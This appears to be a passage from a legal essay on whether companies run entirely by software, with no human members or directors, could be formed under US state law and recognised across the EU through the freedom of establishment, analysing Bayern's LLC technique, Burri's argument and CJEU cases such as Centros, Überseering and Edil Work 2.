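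The four enacted laws probably do not affect Bayern's technique. Idaho and Utah bar government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee excludes AI systems from its definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", as AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports. But Clara asks the state only to register an LLC, which is already a legal person and is not a human being. She does not ask it to recognise her software. Alexander and Caviola likewise say that the laws do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation. They think it might be possible to set up such a corporation and learn from the result.

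The bans could still matter indirectly. In 2019 Bayern argued that courts would have little reason to find his technique absurd, because legislatures were giving software a larger role in companies. Vermont, for example, had just authorised LLCs governed wholly or partly by blockchain technology. Judges in the four states with bans now have evidence of the opposite policy. But founders can easily avoid this problem by forming the company in another state, since American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal governance.

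Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by prohibiting anyone from appointing an AI system to a management role in a company and by barring AI systems from owning property, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). The property ban would not block Bayern's scheme, because the company owns everything in it. The ban on management roles might, if a court treated an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program as an appointment.

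As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving. Clara's storage service only follows fixed rules, so it might fall outside the bill's ban.

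## How free movement rules could carry AI-run companies across the EU

Burri argues that the freedom of establishment lets founders in the EU choose among the member states' company laws, much as American founders choose among the states', even for a company that an AI system runs. Burri outlines the argument in the abstract of *Free Movement of Algorithms* and at more length in his Oxford summary. It has four steps:

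1. A member state's company law gives legal personality to a company that houses an AI system.
2. The company invokes the freedom of establishment to do business in a second member state.
3. The second state must recognise the company's legal personality.
4. The second state may restrict the company only if it has a justification, and no justification stretches to refusing recognition.

Suppose Estonia allowed companies with no members and no human directors. Clara forms her storage company in Tallinn, arranges for the software's decisions to count as the company's acts, and then leaves the company. It opens a branch in Munich, rents rooms for its servers and signs up local customers. One of them, a film studio, stops paying. When the company's lawyer sues, the studio argues that there is no claimant, because German law does not recognise a company without a human director. If Burri is right,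 the Munich court must reject this defence.

### The treaty and the first three judgments

Article 49 of the TFEU grants freedom of establishment to nationals of the member states, and Article 54 extends it to companies. A company qualifies if it was formed under a member state's law and has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. Other member states must then treat it "in the same way as natural persons who are nationals of Member States". Article 54 does not require a company to have human members or directors.

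Burri relies on three judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Daily Mail*, a British investment company wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands and remain a British company. It planned to sell assets after the move without paying British tax on the gains. British law required the Treasury's consent for the move. The CJEU (1988) reasoned that companies are "creatures of national law" and held that the treaty gave the company no right to move without that consent.

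Although the company lost, the case supports Burri's first step. If national law decides whether a company exists, Clara's company does not also have to satisfy a European definition that requires human members. The drawback for Clara is that Estonia could end the company's legal existence.

The second case, the CJEU's *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999), concerned a Danish couple, Mr and Mrs Bryde, who owned an English company that had £100 of unpaid capital and had never traded. They wanted to do all its business through a Danish branch to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register the branch, and the Court held the refusal unlawful because choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law "cannot, in itself, constitute an abuse of the right of establishment". Germany therefore could not turn Clara's company away merely because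 she had picked Estonia for its lax rules, or because all its customers were German.

Burri's third step depends mainly on the CJEU's 2002 judgment in *Überseering*. A Dutch company that owned land in Düsseldorf hired a German builder to refurbish a garage and a motel there, then sued the builder for about 1.16 million marks over paintwork it considered defective. Meanwhile, two Germans living in Düsseldorf had bought all the company's shares. The German courts concluded that the company had moved its real centre of administration to Germany, where it had no legal capacity unless it was formed again under German law. It therefore could not sue, although another German court had apparently ordered it to pay its architects.

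The CJEU held that Germany had to recognise the company's legal capacity under Dutch law. It called recognition a "necessary precondition" for using the freedom of establishment, and refusal an "outright negation" of that freedom. The Court considered it "of little significance" that Germans had acquired all the shares, since the company was still a legal person under Dutch law.

This is very close to the studio's defence in Munich. But Überseering had owners, so the Court had no reason to consider a company without any. A judge who wanted to distinguish the case could point to *Centros*, where the Court described a *national* who wishes to set up a company, and conclude that the freedom exists for people who do business through companies. That is a reasonable reading of the freedom's purpose, but Burri has the stronger argument on the text, because Article 54 contains no such condition.

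### What later judgments add

The CJEU confirmed in *Cartesio* (2008) that the law of a company's home state first decides whether the company may invoke the freedom of establishment. A Hungarian company wanted to move its seat to Italy and stay Hungarian, and the Court allowed Hungary to refuse. The Court compared this question to whether a person is a national of a member state, which national law also decides. On this analogy, a German court should not question whether Clara's company deserves to exist, just as it should not question Estonia's decision to give somebody a passport.

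Under *Cartesio*, the scheme also depends on Estonia keeping its permissive law. If Estonia repealed the law and dissolved the companies formed under it, the other member states would have no companies left to recognise. However, the Court added that a home state may not use compulsory liquidation to stop a company from converting into another member state's form, if that other state accepts the conversion.

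Clara would gain little by converting the company into a German one. In *VALE* (2012), which concerned an Italian company that wanted to become Hungarian, the Court held that a state could not reserve conversion for its own companies. But the legal blog Conflict of Laws reports that the new host state may apply its own rules on how companies are formed and run. To become a GmbH, Clara's company would need a human director, like every other GmbH. It is better off staying Estonian and opening a branch in Germany.

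The law firm Gibson Dunn (2012) pointed to another passage in *VALE*, under which establishment implies doing real business through a fixed establishment in the host state. A branch with unstaffed server rooms probably meets that condition, but a website does not. If the company only sold storage online from Tallinn, it would have to rely on the separate freedom to provide services. The treaty defines a company the same way for that freedom, so the duty of recognition would probably still apply.

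The Court decided *Polbud* in October 2017, three months after Burri finished his chapter. A Polish company had moved its registered office to Luxembourg without moving its real head office. According to the CJEU's press release, *Member States may not impose mandatory liquidation on companies* (2017), the freedom of establishment covers such a move, and Poland could not require the company to liquidate first. This extends Burri's argument from new companies to existing ones. An ordinary Polish storage business could adopt the imagined Estonian form and hand its decisions to software without moving its servers, provided that Estonia accepted it.

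Of the later cases, *Edil Work 2* is the most useful for Burri's argument because it concerned who may take a company's decisions. *A Conflict-of-Laws Rule for Companies at Last* (2024), a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law, describes the facts. An Italian company converted into a Luxembourg company but kept its head office and its only asset, a castle, in Italy. Its director appointed a general agent, who sold the castle. The company then asked an Italian court to annul the sale, arguing that Italian law did not allow the director to delegate powers in this way.

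An Italian statute applied Italian company law to any company with its administration in Italy. The CJEU held in April 2024 that Italy could not have a general rule applying its law to the management of companies established in other member states. *The Italian Supreme Court on EU freedom of establishment for companies* (2025), in the Italian journal RDIPP, reports that Italy's Supreme Court followed the ruling in May 2025 and held that Luxembourg law governed the appointment of the company's agent.

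If software takes the place of the agent, Estonian law would decide whether Clara's company could leave its decisions to a program, and Germany could not automatically impose its rule that directors must be human. EAPIL expects member states to respond by identifying the company law rules that protect creditors, employees or minority shareholders, since they may still apply those. A company without members has no minority shareholders, but Germany could make a serious case about creditors, because German law relies on directors to file for insolvency in time and Clara's company has nobody to do it.

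Gilles Cuniberti pointed out a flaw in the reasoning of *Edil Work 2* in a reply to the post. The Court worried that the company would have to obey two sets of rules, but it did not consider that Luxembourg also looks to a company's real seat and would have applied Italian law itself.

### Justification and human control

In *Centros*, the Court listed four conditions that a member state must meet when it restricts the freedom of establishment. The measure must apply without discrimination, serve an imperative requirement in the general interest, be suitable for achieving its aim, and go no further than necessary. Denmark said it had refused to register the company's branch to protect creditors. But it would have registered the branch if the company had done some business in England, even though Danish creditors would have been just as exposed. The refusal was therefore not suitable for its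 aim.

Burri applies the test to criminal law. If an AI-run company defrauds its customers, prosecutors can pursue a person who controls it, but they may have nobody to charge if nobody does. The gap would be especially wide in Munich, because German law does not hold enterprises criminally liable, as the lawyer Jacob Turner (2019) notes in *Robot Rules*. Burri accepts that a state may close this gap by requiring an uncontrolled company to name a responsible natural person, for instance on its letterhead or in a register.

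He allows measures "exclusively" against companies under no human control. Even then, a state may not deny the company's personality. Denial would violate the freedom of establishment, would not make criminal law easier to enforce, and would go further than enforcement requires. The second reason is the most persuasive. If the Munich court declared that Clara's company did not exist, the software would still be running, the prosecutor would still have no suspect, and the customers could no longer sue the company.

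Burri's limit on measures is harder to accept. *Überseering* lists the interests of creditors, minority shareholders, employees and tax authorities as possible justifications, and these interests still matter when a human has some control over the company. A state could, for example, try to justify compulsory insurance for companies that leave dangerous decisions to software, whether or not a human can intervene. The state would have to show that the insurance was necessary, but Burri's summary seems to rule out the measure from the start.

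What counts as control is also unclear. In the abstract, Burri calls "the measure of control" a key variable, which suggests that control is a matter of degree. In the summary, he writes of companies "not subject to any kind of human control", which sets a very low threshold. Clara could then escape the special rules by keeping a right to switch the software off once a year. The company that rents her disk space can also cut the software off at any time, and the programmer who repairs it can alter it. If all of this counts as control, hardly any company is uncontrolled. A better test would be whether some identifiable person could have prevented the offence.

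Burri pursued the question in *International Law and Artificial Intelligence*, where his fourth argument is that existing international law helps clarify the meaning of control and the limits of delegation.

Criminal law ordinarily punishes people for their own fault, so a court could hardly convict the named person of a fraud that he knew nothing about and could not have stopped. To make the requirement work, the state would have to give him a duty to supervise the company, which he could fulfil only with some power to intervene. That would restore part of the human control that Bayern's technique removed, though the named person need not own the business or run it from day to day.

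Even a letterhead requirement may conflict with EU law. In *Inspire Art* (2003), a case about a British company trading in the Netherlands, the CJEU held that member states may not add to the disclosures that an EU directive requires from branches of companies from other member states. Germany could reply that it was enforcing criminal law rather than company law, but the Court might not agree, so amending the directive would be safer.

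### Which member state would go first?

The argument requires a member state that allows such a company. Germany, the only country in the joint company law article that is still in the EU, does not allow one. When Burri finished the chapter, a British limited liability partnership could still have invoked the freedom of establishment. Clara's American LLCs never could, because she did not form them under a member state's law.

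A German GmbH owned by her LLCs would enjoy full freedom of establishment, and other member states would have little reason to object because they could hold its human director responsible. Burri's argument is bolder when applied to a company with no people in it, but its first step is still hypothetical in that case. The joint article did not examine the other 26 member states, so one of them may be more permissive than Germany.

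Two further conditions limit which companies can benefit. First, Article 54 excludes non-profit bodies, so it would probably not help a charitable foundation that ran the six authors' digital archive for free. Clara's company charges its customers and should qualify, although it has no members to receive the profits. Second, a company that has only a registered office in the EU must show a real and continuous link with a member state's economy before it can open branches, according to a programme that the member states' governments adopted in 1961 and that the Court discussed in *Überseering*. A company with a letterbox in Tallinn and all its servers and customers in Virginia would not meet this condition.

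Host states also have more room to act than Burri's summary suggests. Under *Centros*, they can still take measures against fraud, case by case and on objective evidence. The rules the Brydes avoided concerned only the formation of companies, and the Court distinguished these from rules on carrying on a trade or business. Clara's company would have to obey German data protection and consumer law like any other storage provider in Munich.

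Article 52 of the treaty also allows restrictions on grounds of public policy. Turner, who cites Burri's chapter alongside *Überseering*, notes that this exception is narrow and refers to *Van Duyn* (1974). But in that case the Court allowed the United Kingdom to refuse entry to a Dutch woman coming to work for the Church of Scientology, although the organisation was lawful there. In *Omega* (2004) it allowed the city of Bonn to ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill one another, because the German authorities considered the game an affront to human dignity. The ban could stand even if other member states did not share that view.

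A German court might see a similar affront in a company that makes decisions about people without any person involved. But Bonn only banned a game, and the company that offered it continued to exist. Public policy would more easily justify banning particular activities, such as dismissing employees by algorithm, than refusing to recognise the company. *Überseering* does not quite settle the point, because the Court dealt with creditors, employees and taxes in that case rather than the public policy exception. Germany would still need to explain why banning the activity was not enough.

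Even if host states cannot refuse such companies individually, they can act together through EU legislation. The Court remarked in *Centros* that the EU legislature was always free to harmonise company law completely. The treaty specifically allows the EU to coordinate the safeguards that protect companies' members and creditors, and this requires only a qualified majority. The EU could therefore oblige every member state to require companies to have a human director far more easily than it could create electronic persons.

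### Recognition outside the EU

In his 2016 and 2017 writings on the company law technique, Burri called recognition abroad unclear, but in the chapter he calls it mandatory. The statements are compatible because the second applies only to the internal market. The duty to recognise companies also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through the European Economic Area, but not in Switzerland. Elsewhere, recognition of Clara's company would depend on each country's rules about foreign companies and any treaties it had concluded.

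Burri's *International Law and Artificial Intelligence* discusses personhood as part of an attempt to show where international law needs to adapt. International lawyers would carry out the review he calls for after AI entities with legal personality had emerged, presumably through national company law.
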